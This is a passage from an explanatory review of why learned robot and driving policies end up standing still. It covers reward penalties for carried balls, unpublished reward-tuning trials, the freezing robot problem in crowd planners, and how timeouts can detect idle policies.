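*S2M-Trek* (2026) describes a robot with wheels on its legs that carries loose balls on a plate. The easiest way to keep a ball still is for the robot never to move, so the penalty treats horizontal and vertical ball motion differently. With *v* as the ball's speed relative to the robot, the penalty is 0.05*v*² for horizontal motion and 0.25*v* for vertical motion. At half a metre per second, the vertical penalty is ten times the horizontal one, because a bouncing ball is a stronger warning than a rolling one. According to the paper, the penalties are meant to discourage motion without forcing the robot to freeze.

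A robot commanded to move at 1 m/s earns 1.5 points per step for its speed if it follows the command perfectly, and about 0.03 if it stands still. The horizontal penalty would cancel this difference only if a ball rolled at more than 5 m/s relative to the robot.

### What engineers leave out

These reports come from teams that needed a working robot, and most of the robots did work outside the simulator. This makes their observations credible, including those of several teams that saw a robot stand or wait and traced the behaviour to the reward. The reports are weaker evidence for the remedies, because a team typically changes several things until the robot walks and then publishes the combination. Only the Solo12 study tested a penalty curriculum directly, with three runs per condition.

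Most failed attempts go unpublished. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) asserts that successes in legged locomotion may depend on extensive trial and error in reward tuning, which papers often do not describe. Hwangbo and colleagues, who are more open than most, estimate that an experienced person needs about two days to tune the reward for walking. They spent about a week on a policy for getting up after a fall, changing its cost function several times. There is no record of how many discarded settings produced a robot that stood still, or of how many teams tried a curriculum and saw no benefit.

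The reports are not independent. Aractingi and colleagues credit their curriculum to Hwangbo and colleagues, and Atanassov and colleagues cite the same work for theirs. Hwangbo's and Rudin's teams both worked at ETH Zurich's Robotic Systems Lab. The use of similar curricula in many papers shows that engineers find them useful or at least harmless, but much of the agreement comes from copying an earlier method.

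### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots moving among people can stop even when no learning is involved. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. A planner predicts where each pedestrian will go and searches for a path that avoids them all. In a dense enough crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

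A short calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose that every path across a hall passes ten people, and that the planner gives each of them an independent 1% chance of stepping into the robot's way. The predicted chance of a conflict on any path is then

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

If the planner accepts a predicted risk of at most 5%, it rejects every path and the robot stays where it is. With five people, the predicted risk would have been 4.9% and the robot would have set off.

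Trautman and Krause argued that the robot freezes because its planner predicts each person's movements separately, which leaves out how people in a crowd make room for one another, and that more accurate individual predictions would not fix this. They modelled the movements of the robot and the pedestrians jointly, so that the planner could account for people's cooperation. If cooperation cut the risk per person in the example to 0.1%, the risk for the whole path would fall to about 1%.

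A frozen planner and a learned idle policy can look the same from outside, but they respond to different changes. The planner computes a new decision at every moment, so it sets off without retraining as soon as the crowd thins or someone corrects its predictions. A learned idle policy may stay put even in an empty hall, because it has never learned what to do there. Correcting a prediction helps only if the policy uses that prediction, and the designer usually has to change the reward or the training and then retrain the policy.

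The two problems can also combine. If the simulated pedestrians in training walk straight ahead and never give way, crossing a dense crowd is dangerous in the simulator, and the agent may correctly learn to wait. On a real pavement, where people often give way, the same policy is too cautious. Neither a curriculum nor an exploration bonus would fix this, because waiting is already the best policy in the simulated crowd.

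### Counting stops in navigation and driving

For wheeled robots and cars, the most useful figure for detecting freezing is the share of trips that time out. Timeouts revealed the motionless planner in the pedestrian study mentioned in the first section. The same check works for learned policies, but a timeout alone does not show whether the robot never set out or got lost.

The evidence on learned driving is weaker than the evidence on walking. Knox and colleagues argue from the rewards that a car can learn not to move, but they do not count how many cars do so. Mani and colleagues' driving scores do not distinguish cars that stay parked from cars that drive badly. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record how many cars never leave their starting position and how many stop on the road without a reason.

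Where a car stops also changes the calculation. Staying in a parking space is close to the worked example, in which idling carries no penalty or risk, but a car that halts in a traffic lane may be hit by another vehicle. As with the idle robot that other objects can hit, the break-even penalty rises as the risk of staying put approaches the risk of driving on. On a busy road, a heavy collision penalty may therefore favour driving, if the agent has encountered the danger of stopping. In a simulator where other vehicles always brake in time, the agent learns that stopping in the lane is safe.
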